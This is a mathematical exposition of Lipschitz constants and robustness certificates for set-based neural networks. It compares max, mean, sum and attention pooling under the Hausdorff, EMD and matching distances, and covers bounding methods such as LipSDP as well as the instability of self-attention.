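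Networks with maximum pooling can approximate exactly those functions that are uniformly continuous in the Hausdorff distance. For mean pooling, the condition is uniform continuity in EMD. Uniform continuity is weaker than a finite Lipschitz constant. For any tolerance on the output change, it requires a limit on the input change that works for all inputs, but the output change need not stay within a fixed multiple of the input change. One hidden layer in the element network and one in the output network are enough if the activation functions are continuous and not polynomials.

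The diameter of a set, the largest distance between two of its elements, has Lipschitz constant at most 2 under the Hausdorff distance, so maximum pooling can approximate it. The centre of mass has Lipschitz constant 1 under EMD, so mean pooling can approximate it. When sets may be arbitrarily large, constant functions are the only ones that both kinds of pooling can approximate, so maximum pooling cannot approximate the centre of mass, nor can mean pooling approximate the diameter.

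Take the set $\{0, 10\}$ and replace the 0 with $n$ different points, all within $1/n$ of 0. As $n$ grows, the Hausdorff distance from the new set to $\{0,10\}$ shrinks to zero. The EMD from the new set to $\{0\}$ also shrinks to zero, because nearly all the mass is now close to 0. A function continuous in both distances must therefore give $\{0,10\}$ and $\{0\}$ the same value. Replacing the 10 in the same way shows that $\{0,10\}$ and $\{10\}$ have the same value. The same argument works for other points and for sets of other sizes, so every set has the same value. The argument requires only that the region has no isolated points, so that there are always enough different points close to the one being replaced.

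The argument needs sets that grow without bound, so the result does not carry over to sets of limited size. At a fixed size $M$, the maximum is $M$-Lipschitz under EMD, as shown above, and hence uniformly continuous. The fixed-size version of the theorem in Bueno's thesis then implies that mean pooling can approximate the maximum, and therefore any network that uses maximum pooling.

The reverse is false from three elements upwards. Take ten points in the unit disc, with one at $(-1,0)$, one at $(1,0)$ and the other eight close to $(-1,0)$. The centre of mass is near $(-0.8, 0)$. If the eight are close to $(1,0)$ instead, it is near $(0.8, 0)$. Both clouds are close in Hausdorff distance to the two-point set $\{(-1,0),(1,0)\}$, so a network with maximum pooling gives them nearly the same output once the eight points are close enough. That output must be wrong by about 0.8 or more on one of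 them. For $k$ points, the thesis proves that the largest error is at least

$$\frac{k-2}{2k} \times \text{the diameter of the region},$$

however wide the network and however large its Lipschitz constant. An untrained guess does little worse in this respect. Always answering with the centre of the disc gives an error of at most 1.

Bueno tested this on a network with maximum pooling and about 500,000 trainable parameters, trained to predict the centre of mass on one million random ten-point clouds in the unit disc. For randomly chosen pairs of points, Bueno moved the remaining eight towards one or the other until the network's outputs nearly agreed. Every pair yielded a cloud with an error at least as large as the theory predicts. Such clouds are rare in uniform random samples, and training minimised squared error on those samples, so a network can have a small average error and still fail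 badly on the rare clouds.

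## Proofs for whole networks: multiplying the bounds of the parts

The Lipschitz constant of a set network is at most the product of the constants of its element network, pooling step and output network. The previous section gave the constant for pooling. The element and output networks are ordinary networks that map vectors to vectors, and the whole-network proofs work with any valid bounds on their constants.

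### Bounding the element and output networks

Both networks alternate affine layers, which multiply by a weight matrix and add a bias vector, with activation functions. As before, an affine layer has constant $\|W\|_2$, the largest singular value of its matrix $W$, and ReLU has constant 1, as do other usual activations such as tanh. For a network $f$ with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_k$, this gives

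$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \le \|W_k\|_2 \cdots \|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2.$$

The power method estimates each factor. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by $W$ and then by the transpose of $W$, rescales it to length one and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and the estimate is the amount by which $W$ stretches the final vector. The estimate approaches the largest singular value from below, so a proof must add a small margin to account for stopping early.

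The product is easy to compute but often far too large; *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it the "trivial bound". The exact constant is much harder to compute. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer, each hidden neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero, so near almost every input the network acts as the matrix $W_2 D W_1$, where $D$ is diagonal with ones for the active neurons and zeros for the rest. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of $W_2 D W_1$ over all patterns $D$ that some input produces, and $n$ hidden neurons allow up to $2^n$ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved the NP-hardness mentioned in the first section by showing that a fast method for computing the constant would also solve a known hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube.

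The problem is easier when the input has few coordinates. Scaman and Virmaux note that for up to about five, a grid search over inputs can locate the steepest region. This is feasible for the element network of a plain point cloud, which takes only three coordinates. A grid can miss a small steep region, so the result is an estimate from below, not a proved upper bound, but it indicates how loose a proved bound may be. A grid search is infeasible for the output network, which takes the whole pooled vector, typically with 64 coordinates or more.

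Scaman and Virmaux also estimate how far the product can overshoot. It is exact only if each layer's most stretched output direction, after the activation, lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. An activation can do little to align them, since it only scales each coordinate by a factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the two directions are random unit vectors $u$ and $v$ with $n$ coordinates. The best possible alignment keeps the positive terms of $\sum_i u_i v_i$ and discards the negative ones, which for large $n$ leaves

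$$\tfrac12 \sum_i |u_i v_i| \;\approx\; \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{2}{\pi} = \tfrac1\pi.$$

If each matrix also has one singular value far above the rest, each activation layer reduces the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about $\pi$ that the product does not include. With five affine layers and four activation layers between them, the product is about $\pi^4 \approx 97$ times too large. Trained matrices are neither random nor dominated by one direction, and Scaman and Virmaux present this reduction as the best improvement one can hope for.

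Their method SeqLip recovers part of the lost tightness by splitting the network into pairs of neighbouring matrices and maximising the norm of each pair over all diagonal scalings between them. For layers of up to about 20 neurons, it can try every pattern of scalings. For larger layers, they use a greedy search, which came within 1% of the optimum wherever they could check. But the greedy search can miss the maximum and return too small a number, so its result is an estimate and not a Lipschitz bound.

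### Semidefinite programming

A tighter bound that is still a proof comes from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, LipSDP, replaces each activation by an inequality that it always satisfies. Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. The values entering the hidden neurons differ by $\Delta z = W_1 \Delta x$, and the values leaving them by $\Delta h$. Between any two points the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so $\Delta h_i$ never has the opposite sign to $\Delta z_i$ and is never larger in size:

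$$\Delta h_i\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta h_i) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every neuron } i.$$

Now suppose we can find weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and a number $L$ such that

$$\|W_2 \Delta h\|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta h_i\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta h_i) \;\le\; L^2 \|\Delta x\|^2$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, including pairs that no real network would produce. For the real network the sum is never negative, so dropping it leaves $\|W_2 \Delta h\| \le L\|\Delta x\|$, which is a Lipschitz bound. Both sides are quadratic in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, so the condition amounts to saying that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. That matrix depends linearly on $L^2$ and the weights $\lambda_i$. Minimising $L^2$ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of problem with a convex set of solutions, for which standard solvers find the global minimum.

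In the first section's example, one layer doubles the horizontal coordinate and halves the vertical one, and the next layer does the reverse. With a ReLU between them, the true constant is still 1 and the product of norms is still 4. Here the program splits into one small problem per coordinate, and the weights $\lambda = (\tfrac14, 4)$ give the exact bound $L = 1$. If both neurons must share one weight, the best provable bound is 2.125.

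Fazlyab and colleagues let the number of weights range from one per layer to roughly the square of the number of hidden neurons. The most detailed version adds a constraint for every pair of neurons, and in their 2019 experiments its bounds came close to a simple lower bound on the true constant. Later researchers found counterexamples to this version. The pair constraint assumes that the difference between two neurons obeys the same slope limits as a single neuron. For example, when one ReLU neuron's input rises from −1 to 0, its output stays at 0, and when another's input rises from 0 to 0.5, its output rises by 0.5. The first input rises by 0.5 more than the second, but the first output rises by 0.5 less, which is a slope of −1. The 2019 bounds that used pair terms are therefore not proven. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restates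 the theorem with one weight per neuron and no pair terms, as in the derivation above.

LipSDP's matrix has a row for every input coordinate and every hidden neuron, so deep networks soon exhaust memory. Most of the matrix's entries are zero, and *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this to replace the one large condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones, without losing accuracy. ECLipsE, a more recent method, works through the layers one at a time. Its memory use does not grow with depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026).

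*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends this approach to local bounds, which hold only for inputs in a stated region. Within a small region many neurons stay on or stay off, so the program can use narrower slope limits for them. As the region shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the network's derivative there.

These methods suit set networks well. The element network processes one element at a time, so the size of the program does not depend on the number of elements. For an element network with three inputs and one hidden layer of 64 neurons, the matrix has 67 rows whether the cloud holds 100 points or 100,000. Local bounds can also be used. If every point lies in the unit ball, the bound on the element network only needs to hold in that ball, because the proofs below only compare the element network's outputs at points from the two sets.

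### Combining the three parts

Let $L_\phi$ and $L_\rho$ be Lipschitz bounds for the element network $\phi$ and the output network $\rho$, and write $\phi(X)$ for the multiset of vectors that $\phi$ produces from the elements of $X$. The pooling constants bound the distance between the pooled vectors in terms of the distance between $\phi(X)$ and $\phi(Y)$. To finish the proof, we need to bound that distance in terms of the distance between $X$ and $Y$.

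Applying $\phi$ to every element of both sets multiplies each of the three distances by at most $L_\phi$. For EMD, the optimal plan for moving the mass of $X$ onto $Y$ also gives a plan for moving $\phi(X)$ onto $\phi(Y)$, in which mass travels at most $L_\phi$ times as far. For the Hausdorff distance, each $v$ in one set has some $u$ in the other within $d_H(X,Y)$, so $\phi(u)$ lies within $L_\phi\, d_H(X,Y)$ of $\phi(v)$. For the matching distance between sets of equal size, the best pairing of $X$ with $Y$ also pairs $\phi(X)$ with $\phi(Y)$, and the points in each pair are at most $L_\phi$ times as far apart.

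The whole-network bound for mean pooling now takes one line:

$$\|f(X) - f(Y)\| \le L_\rho\,\|\operatorname{mean}\phi(X) - \operatorname{mean}\phi(Y)\| \le L_\rho\, d_{\text{EMD}}(\phi(X),\phi(Y)) \le L_\rho L_\phi\, d_{\text{EMD}}(X,Y).$$

For the maximum, the same argument, using the Hausdorff distance, gives the Lipschitz bound $\sqrt K\,L_\rho L_\phi$, where $K$ is the width of the pooled vector. Nikolentzos and Skianis prove both bounds for sets of any size up to $M$, and further bounds for sets of exactly $M$ elements.

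For example, if the element network's two layers have norms 2.0 and 1.5, and the output network's two layers have norms 1.2 and 1.0, then $L_\phi = 2.0 \times 1.5 = 3.0$ and $L_\rho = 1.2 \times 1.0 = 1.2$, so $L_\rho L_\phi = 3.6$. The last column of the table uses these values with a pooled width of 64 and sets of either up to or exactly 100 elements.

| Pooling | Distance | Set sizes | Bound | Example |
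|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | EMD | any | $L_\rho L_\phi$ | 3.6 |
| Mean | matching | exactly $M$ | $L_\rho L_\phi / M$ | 0.036 |
| Sum | matching | exactly $M$ | $L_\rho L_\phi$ | 3.6 |
| Sum | EMD | exactly $M$ | $M L_\rho L_\phi$ | 360 |
| Maximum | Hausdorff | any | $\sqrt K\, L_\rho L_\phi$ | 28.8 |
| Maximum | matching | exactly $M$ | $L_\rho L_\phi$ | 3.6 |
| Maximum | EMD | up to $M$ | $M L_\rho L_\phi$ | 360 |

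The last row relies on the previous section's proof that the maximum is $M$-Lipschitz under EMD for sets of different sizes. Nikolentzos and Skianis state this result only for sets of equal size.

A smaller number in the table does not necessarily mean a more stable network, because the rows use different distances to measure the input change. The two rows for the mean give the same bound for sets of 100 elements, since the matching distance is then 100 times the EMD. For the maximum, the output changes by at most 3.6 times the matching distance or 28.8 times the Hausdorff distance, whichever is smaller. The matching bound is smaller when the matching distance is less than eight times the Hausdorff distance, which is typical when only a few points have moved.

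With mean or sum pooling, merging two matrices can lower the bound. If the element network ends in an affine layer $W$ with no activation after it, and the output network begins with a matrix $V$, then pooling commutes with both. Apart from biases, applying $W$, averaging and applying $V$ is the same as averaging and then applying the single matrix $VW$. The bound can then use $\|VW\|_2$, which is at most $\|V\|_2\|W\|_2$ and often smaller. Nikolentzos and Skianis use networks of this kind in their experiments on whole-network bounds, with one affine layer, pooling and a second affine layer. For their mean-pooling version, the exact Lipschitz constant of these three steps under EMD is $\|VW\|_2$. Max pooling does not commute with matrices, so $V$ and $W$ cannot be merged this way.

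### Which dimension goes under the square root

Nikolentzos and Skianis write the Hausdorff bound for maximum networks with a factor $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the input elements. But the factor comes from the pooling step, which acts on the $K$-dimensional output of the element network, so in general it has to be $\sqrt K$. In their point-cloud experiments, the points have 3 coordinates and the pooled width is 64, so $\sqrt d$ is 1.73 and $\sqrt K$ is 8. For the example network, the corresponding bounds would be 6.2 and 28.8.

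A small example shows that a bound with $\sqrt d$ can fail. Let the elements be points on a line, so that $d = 1$, and let the element network compute 64 tent-shaped features. Feature $k$ equals 1 at the position $2k$, falls to 0 at $2k-1$ and $2k+1$, and is 0 everywhere else. A small ReLU network can compute this. As a point moves along the line, only one feature changes at a time, with slope 1 or −1, so $L_\phi = 1$. The sets $\{2, 4, \dots, 128\}$ and $\{3, 5, \dots, 129\}$ have Hausdorff distance 1. The maximum of every feature is 1 over the first set and 0 over the second, so the pooled vectors are $\sqrt{64} = 8$ apart. The bound with $\sqrt d$ would be only 1. Three-dimensional points along a line also give a distance of 8, while the bound would be 1.73.

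The networks in those experiments happen to be an exception. Their element network is a single affine layer $v \mapsto Wv + b$, so feature $k$ has Lipschitz constant $\|w_k\|$, where $w_k$ is row $k$ of $W$. Its maximum over the set therefore moves by at most $\|w_k\|\,d_H(X,Y)$. Combining the coordinates gives

$$\|\max\phi(X) - \max\phi(Y)\| \le \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|w_k\|^2\Big)^{1/2} d_H(X,Y) = \|W\|_F\, d_H(X,Y).$$

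The squared Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F^2$ is also the sum of the squared singular values, and a matrix with three columns has at most three nonzero singular values. So $\|W\|_F \le \sqrt3\,\|W\|_2$, and $\sqrt3$ is a valid factor for these networks. It is not valid in general if the element network has a hidden layer.

The same calculation improves the bound for deeper element networks. If $W$ is the last layer, we can replace $\sqrt K\,\|W\|_2$ by $\|W\|_F$, which is never larger. In the example, $\|W\|_2 = 1.5$, so $\|W\|_F$ is between 1.5 and 12. If it is 5, the Hausdorff bound falls from 28.8 to $2.0 \times 5 \times 1.2 = 12$.

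### Sum networks and the output at zero

Nikolentzos and Skianis show that a sum network may have no finite Lipschitz constant under the matching distance when sets can be of any size, because of the biases in the element network. The bound $L_\rho L_\phi$ therefore does not always hold for sets of any size, even though the sum itself has constant 1 for them.

Suppose the element network is $\phi(v) = v + 1$ on the real line and there is no output network. The sets $\{3\}$ and $\{3, 0\}$ are at matching distance 0, since an unpaired zero adds nothing to the distance. The element network turns them into $\{4\}$ and $\{4, 1\}$, whose sums are 4 and 5. There is no finite Lipschitz constant even if the data contain no zero vectors. Nikolentzos and Skianis compare $\{c\}$ with $\{c, c\}$ for a small positive $c$. The matching distance is $c$ and the sums differ by $c + 1$, so the ratio grows without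 limit as $c$ approaches 0.

In the stretching argument, the step that fails is the one for unpaired elements. An unpaired $v$ costs $\|v\|$ before the element network and $\|\phi(v)\|$ after it, and the Lipschitz property only gives

$$\|\phi(v)\| \le \|\phi(v) - \phi(0)\| + \|\phi(0)\| \le L_\phi\|v\| + \|\phi(0)\|.$$

If $X$ has $m$ elements and $Y$ has $n$, there are $|m-n|$ unpaired elements. Adding up the costs gives an inequality that holds for every sum network:

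$$\|f(X) - f(Y)\| \le L_\rho\Big(L_\phi\, d_M(X,Y) + |m-n|\,\|\phi(0)\|\Big).$$

Suppose the example network pools by a sum and its element network outputs a vector of length 0.5 at zero. If two sets differ in size by three elements, the bound on the distance between their outputs is 3.6 times the matching distance plus $1.2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 1.8$. The added term is zero when the sets have the same size.

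The term also vanishes if $\phi(0) = 0$, and the network then has the bound $L_\rho L_\phi$ for all set sizes. Nikolentzos and Skianis meet this condition by omitting the biases from the element network. This works with ReLU and tanh, which map zero to zero, but not with the sigmoid, which maps zero to one half. Omitting the biases also limits what the element network can compute. A ReLU network without biases satisfies $\phi(cv) = c\,\phi(v)$ for every $c \ge 0$, so it cannot, for example, respond only to points near a particular location away from the origin.

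A less restrictive repair keeps the biases and subtracts the output at zero, replacing $\phi(v)$ by $\phi(v) - \phi(0)$. This doesn't change the Lipschitz constant of the element network. Yao, Levin and Díaz (2026), in *Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality*, impose the same condition, $\phi(0) = 0$, on networks that take sets of every size, so that padding a set with zeros doesn't change the output. They also allow infinite sequences of elements, where the condition alone is not enough because the sum can diverge if $\phi$ shrinks too slowly near zero. If $\phi$ is Lipschitz and the lengths of the elements have a finite sum, the sum of the outputs $\phi(v)$ converges, since $\|\phi(v)\| \le L_\phi\|v\|$.

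With either repair, the network can no longer count elements by adding up a 1 for each. No function with a finite constant under the matching distance can count, because adding zeros to a multiset does not change the distance. Where the count matters, as with the number of particles in a jet, it is better to keep the bias and change the distance. Adding a fixed penalty $c$ for every unpaired element gives the distance $d_M(X,Y) + c\,|m-n|$. With $c = \|\phi(0)\|/L_\phi$, the sum network has the bound $L_\rho L_\phi$ in this distance, by the general inequality. For any positive $c$, the new distance also separates $\{1\}$ from $\{1, 0\}$, so it is a metric on all multisets.

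Removing the biases from $\phi$ also fixes the bound for maximum networks if $\phi$ ends in a ReLU. Then $\phi(0) = 0$ and no feature is negative, so by the previous section's padding argument, the bound $L_\rho L_\phi$ under the matching distance holds for all set sizes. Subtracting $\phi(0)$ instead is not enough, because it can make features negative.

### Layers in which elements interact

So far the element network has treated each element on its own. Some networks let elements influence each other before pooling. De Bie, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution-Based Invariant Deep Networks for Learning Meta-Features*, designed such a network to describe entire datasets, treating each dataset as a set of labelled examples. One of their layers takes a set $\{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$ and returns another set of $n$ elements, in which $z_i$ becomes an average over all its partners:

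$$a_i = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \psi(z_i, z_j).$$

Suppose $\psi$ has Lipschitz constant at most $C$ in each of its two arguments. Let $\{z'_1, \dots, z'_m\}$ be a second set with outputs $b_1, \dots, b_m$, and let $D$ be the EMD between the two input sets. We get from $a_i$ to $b_k$ in two steps. Replacing $z_i$ by $z'_k$ in the first argument moves the average by at most $C\|z_i - z'_k\|$. Replacing the set of partners changes the mean of a $C$-Lipschitz function, which moves it by at most $C D$. Hence

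$$\|a_i - b_k\| \le C\,\|z_i - z'_k\| + C D.$$

When we average this over the optimal transport plan between the inputs, the first term also becomes $CD$. The EMD between the output sets is then at most $2CD$, so an interaction layer is $2C$-Lipschitz. The factor 2 is necessary because with $\psi(z, z') = z + z'$, shifting every element by a vector $v$ shifts every output by $2v$.

De Bie and colleagues state the constant as $2rC$, where $r$ is the number of coordinates in each output. The derivation above does not need the factor $r$ if $C$ bounds how far the whole output vector moves. Their distance and the network also both ignore the order of the columns in a dataset, so the bound still holds after minimising over column orders, as it did for element orders.

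These layers map sets to sets, so their Lipschitz constants multiply when the layers are stacked. For example, three interaction layers with $C = 1$, followed by mean pooling, have the bound $2^3 = 8$ under EMD, and each additional such layer doubles the bound.

PointNet's alignment networks create another kind of interaction. Because the matrix $A(X)$ that multiplies each point depends on the whole cloud, the output is a product of two quantities that both vary with the input. For a point $v$ of $X$ and a point $u$ of $Y$,

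$$\|A(X)v - A(Y)u\| \le \|A(X)\|_2\,\|v - u\| + \|A(X) - A(Y)\|_2\,\|u\|.$$

The last term grows with the length of $u$, so this argument gives no bound if points can be arbitrarily far from the origin. If every point lies within distance $R$ of the origin, the matrices have norm at most $B$, and the alignment network has constant $L_A$ under the Hausdorff distance, then the whole step has the bound $B + L_A R$. A certificate for the full published model must include this factor for each of its two alignment networks, and $R$ for the second must bound the lengths of the vectors that reach it.

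## Attention pooling: where the proof fails and what can be recovered

Mean pooling gives every element the same weight. Attention pooling computes the weights from the elements:

$$f(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(v_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^m e^{s(v_j)}}.$$

The function $s$ gives each element a score, and the softmax formula on the right turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Nikolentzos and Skianis use the score $s(v) = q^\top g(Wv)$, where $g$ is an activation function. The matrix $W$ and the vector $q$, called the query, are learned during training. If all scores are equal, the output is the ordinary mean, which has Lipschitz constant 1 under EMD. For other choices of $W$ and $q$, attention pooling can have no finite Lipschitz constant under any of the three distances, even for sets of equal size.

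Self-attention, the central layer of the Transformer, uses the same softmax, but each element supplies its own query and the layer returns one vector per element, so it maps a set to a set. The Set Transformer, a version for unordered inputs, uses self-attention to let elements influence each other and then pools them by attention with trained queries. A Lipschitz bound for such a network has to cover both steps.

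### The counterexample

When the elements are numbers, the formula above with $W = -1$, $q = 1$ and a ReLU gives the score $s(v) = \max(0, -v)$. In $\{100, 0.1\}$ both scores are 0, so each element has weight 0.5 and the output is 50.05. In $\{100, -0.1\}$ the scores are 0 and 0.1, so the weight of 100 falls to 0.475 and the output is 47.45.

The output changes by 2.6. The EMD between the sets is 0.1, because half of the mass moves by 0.2, and the Hausdorff and matching distances are both 0.2. The ratio of output change to EMD is therefore 26. Replacing 100 with 1,000 leaves all three distances the same but raises the output change to 25.1, so the ratio grows about tenfold. The ratio increases without limit as the far element moves further away.

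The derivative shows where the instability comes from. If element $v_k$ moves by a small vector $\delta$, the output moves by approximately

$$\alpha_k\,\delta \;+\; \alpha_k\,\big(\nabla s(v_k)\cdot\delta\big)\,\big(v_k - f(X)\big).$$

The first term comes from the element's own movement, as in an ordinary weighted mean. The second comes from the change in the element's weight and is proportional to the distance between the element and the output. That distance is unbounded if elements can be arbitrarily far apart. Capping the scores does not help, because even a small shift of weight between distant elements moves the output a long way.

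The failure does not depend on the ReLU either. If the score of a point in the plane is its first coordinate, the points $(0, 100)$ and $(0, -100)$ get equal weights and the output is the origin. Shifting the upper point to $(0.1, 100)$ raises its weight to 0.525 and moves the output by about 5, although the EMD between the two sets is only 0.05.

### Why the repair for self-attention does not carry over

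Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard self-attention, which scores each pair of elements by their dot product, has no finite Lipschitz constant. The set of numbers $\{0, 100, -100\}$, with the score $x_i x_j$, shows how a small change in one element can change its output a lot. The element 0 has score 0 with every element, so its output is the unweighted average, 0. If it moves to 0.01, its scores with 100 and −100 become 1 and −1, and its output jumps to 57.5.

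Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product by a negative squared distance, $-\|W x_i - W x_j\|^2$ up to scaling. Both elements must pass through the same matrix $W$. Each element is then at distance zero from its own query and has the highest possible score there, so an element far away gets an exponentially small weight in comparison. For $N$ elements, the weighted average of the squared distances is at most the number $c$ that solves

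$$c\,e^{c+1} = N - 1,$$

which is about 4.4 for 1,000 elements. This limits how far the output can move through changes in weight. The resulting Lipschitz bound does not depend on how large the elements are, but in Euclidean distance it grows with their number, roughly as $\sqrt N \log N$.

In attention pooling, the query is a fixed vector, and the set may have no element near it. Let the query be 0, let the score of an element $v$ be its negative squared distance to the query, $-v^2$, and take the set $\{100, -100\}$. Both elements are equally far from the query, so the output is 0. If −100 moves to −99.9, its score rises by about 20, it takes almost all the weight, and the output jumps to −99.9. In self-attention with the same distance-based scores, this change barely affects the output, because each element keeps almost all of its weight on itself.

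Nikolentzos and Skianis prove the failure for a variant that uses the unsquared distance. With a query of 0.1 and the same $W$ and ReLU as before, $\{100, 0.1\}$ and $\{100, -0.1\}$ receive the same weights as in the original counterexample, so the outputs again differ by 2.6. Their paper gives the query the opposite sign, which shifts the weight the other way but does not change the conclusion.

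### What bounded inputs recover

Suppose every element has length at most $R$, every score lies between $-S$ and $S$, and the score function has Lipschitz constant at most $\ell$. Attention pooling is a ratio of two means:

$$f(X) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{v\in X}\, e^{s(v)} v}{\operatorname{mean}_{v\in X}\, e^{s(v)}}.$$

To compare two sets $X$ and $Y$, write $p = f(Y)$ and let $h(v) = e^{s(v)}(v - p)$. The mean of $h$ over $Y$ is zero, because $p$ is the weighted average of $Y$. Hence

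$$f(X) - f(Y) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{X} h - \operatorname{mean}_{Y} h}{\operatorname{mean}_{X} e^{s}}.$$

The denominator is at least $e^{-S}$. In $h$, the factor $e^{s(v)}$ is at most $e^S$ and has Lipschitz constant at most $e^S\ell$, while $v - p$ has length at most $2R$ and constant 1. So $h$ has constant at most $e^S(1 + 2R\ell)$, and its means over $X$ and $Y$ differ by at most that number times the EMD. Dividing by $e^{-S}$ gives

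$$\|f(X) - f(Y)\| \le e^{2S}(1 + 2R\ell)\; d_{\text{EMD}}(X, Y)$$

for sets of any size. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) also derives estimates in this distance for attention on bounded inputs. An advantage of the approach, according to *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020), is that it can compare sentences of different lengths.

Adding the same number to all scores does not change the weights, so $2S$ can be replaced by the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. That gap is at most $2R\ell$, which gives the bound $e^{2R\ell}(1 + 2R\ell)$. The exponential is unavoidable if sets can have any size. For example, suppose $n$ elements are at $-R$ on a line, an element at $v$ has score $\ell v$, and one element moves to $R$. The EMD is $2R/n$. The moved element has weight $e^{2R\ell}/(e^{2R\ell} + n - 1)$, and the output moves by $2R$ times that weight. As $n$ grows,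 the ratio of output change to EMD approaches $e^{2R\ell}$.

For points in the unit ball and $\ell = 5$, the bound is about 242,000. If one point in a cloud of 1,000 moves by 0.01, the EMD is at most 0.00001, and the bound limits the change in the output to about 2.4. But the output is an average of points in the unit ball, so it cannot move by more than 2 anyway, and the bound is valid but uninformative here.

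In a full network, the exponent can be much larger. If the input points have length at most $R_0$, the vectors that reach the pooling step have length at most $L_\phi R_0 + \|\phi(0)\|$. For the usual activations, $\ell$ is at most $\|q\|\,\|W\|_2$. With $R_0 = 1$, $L_\phi = 3$, $\phi(0) = 0$, $\|q\| = 5$ and $\|W\|_2 = 2$, the pooling bound alone is about $7 \times 10^{27}$.

### Smaller bounds in other distances

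Moving a tiny amount of mass far changes EMD very little, but attention can then give that mass a large weight. Other distances increase more under such a change, and their bounds avoid the exponential. Given two sets of $M$ elements each, we can move each element in a straight line to its partner in the best pairing. By the derivative formula, moving $v_k$ changes the output at a rate of at most $\alpha_k(1 + \ell\|v_k - f(X)\|)$. The distance from $v_k$ to the output is $1 - \alpha_k$ times its distance to the weighted mean of the other elements, so it is at most $2R(1-\alpha_k)$. Since $\alpha_k(1-\alpha_k)$ never exceeds $\tfrac14$, the rate is at most $1 + R\ell/2$. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most $1 + R\ell/2$ under the matching distance and at most $M$ times that under EMD.

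If many elements move at once, the fact that the weights sum to 1 gives a better bound. Suppose no element moves by more than $\delta$. Adding up the derivative over all elements gives at most

$$\delta\Big(1 + \ell \sum_k \alpha_k \|v_k - f(X)\|\Big) \le \delta\,(1 + R\ell).$$

The sum is the average distance from the weighted mean. This is at most the standard deviation, which is at most $R$ for points in a ball of radius $R$. Attention pooling therefore has the bound $1 + R\ell$ under the Wasserstein-$\infty$ distance, which is the length of the longest single movement. For sets of different sizes, the same argument works with pieces of mass in place of elements.

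The last column uses $R = 1$, $\ell = 5$ and $M = 1{,}000$.

| Distance | Set sizes | Bound for attention pooling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMD | any | $e^{2R\ell}(1+2R\ell)$ | 242,000 |
| EMD | exactly $M$ | $M(1+R\ell/2)$ | 3,500 |
| Matching | exactly $M$ | $1+R\ell/2$ | 3.5 |
| Wasserstein-$\infty$ | any | $1+R\ell$ | 6 |

If one point moves by 0.01, the matching bound limits the output change to 0.035. If all 1,000 points move by 0.01, the Wasserstein-$\infty$ bound limits it to 0.06. Bounding the inputs does not give attention pooling a Lipschitz constant under the Hausdorff distance, or under the matching distance for sets of different sizes, because the mean is a special case of attention pooling and has no Lipschitz constant under either distance.

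### Self-attention on bounded inputs

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, studied how the constant of self-attention depends on the radius $R$ and the number of elements $n$. Let $A$ be the matrix that produces the scores $x_i^\top A^\top x_j$, and let $V$ be the matrix that the layer applies to the weighted averages. In the Frobenius distance, the Lipschitz constant is at most

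$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|_2\,\Big(\|A\|_2^2R^4(4n+1) + n\Big)^{1/2},$$

which grows like $\sqrt n$ and like $R^2$. A second bound holds for every $n$ but is exponential in $R^2$:

$$\|V\|_2\,\big(1 + 3\|A\|_2R^2\big)\,e^{2\|A\|_2R^2}.$$

With both matrix norms equal to 1, the two formulas give these values:

| Radius | First bound, $n = 100$ | First bound, $n = 10{,}000$ | Second bound, any $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
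| 1 | 39 | 387 | 30 |
| 2 | 140 | 1,396 | 38,800 |
| 10 | 3,470 | 34,600 | $2 \times 10^{89}$ |

Both kinds of growth occur for some inputs. The factor $\sqrt n$ appears when one element has most of the weight in every element's average. Moving that element by $\delta$ then moves all $n$ outputs by about $\delta$, which is $\sqrt n\,\delta$ in Frobenius distance. Castin and colleagues prove a matching lower bound in $n$ as long as $n$ is not exponentially large in $R^2$, a condition that the language models BERT and GPT-2 easily meet on real text. For exponentially large $n$, they construct inputs whose constant grows exponentially in $R^2$. Like the pooling example above, these inputs consist of one isolated vector and a cluster of all the others.

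For a set network, mean pooling after self-attention cancels the factor of $\sqrt n$, because the mean has Lipschitz constant $1/\sqrt n$ in the Frobenius distance. For $R = 1$, unit norms and 1,000 elements, the first bound is 122 for the self-attention layer alone and 3.9 for the layer followed by the mean.

On real text, the growth was slower than the worst case, except in trained GPT-2. Castin and colleagues computed the local constant, the norm of the derivative at a given input, for passages of up to 100 tokens (words or word pieces) from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news stories. In BERT, it grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$ with the number of tokens $n$, and as $\sqrt n$ on inputs they built to be unstable. In trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because the vectors entering the attention layer had larger norms in longer passages.

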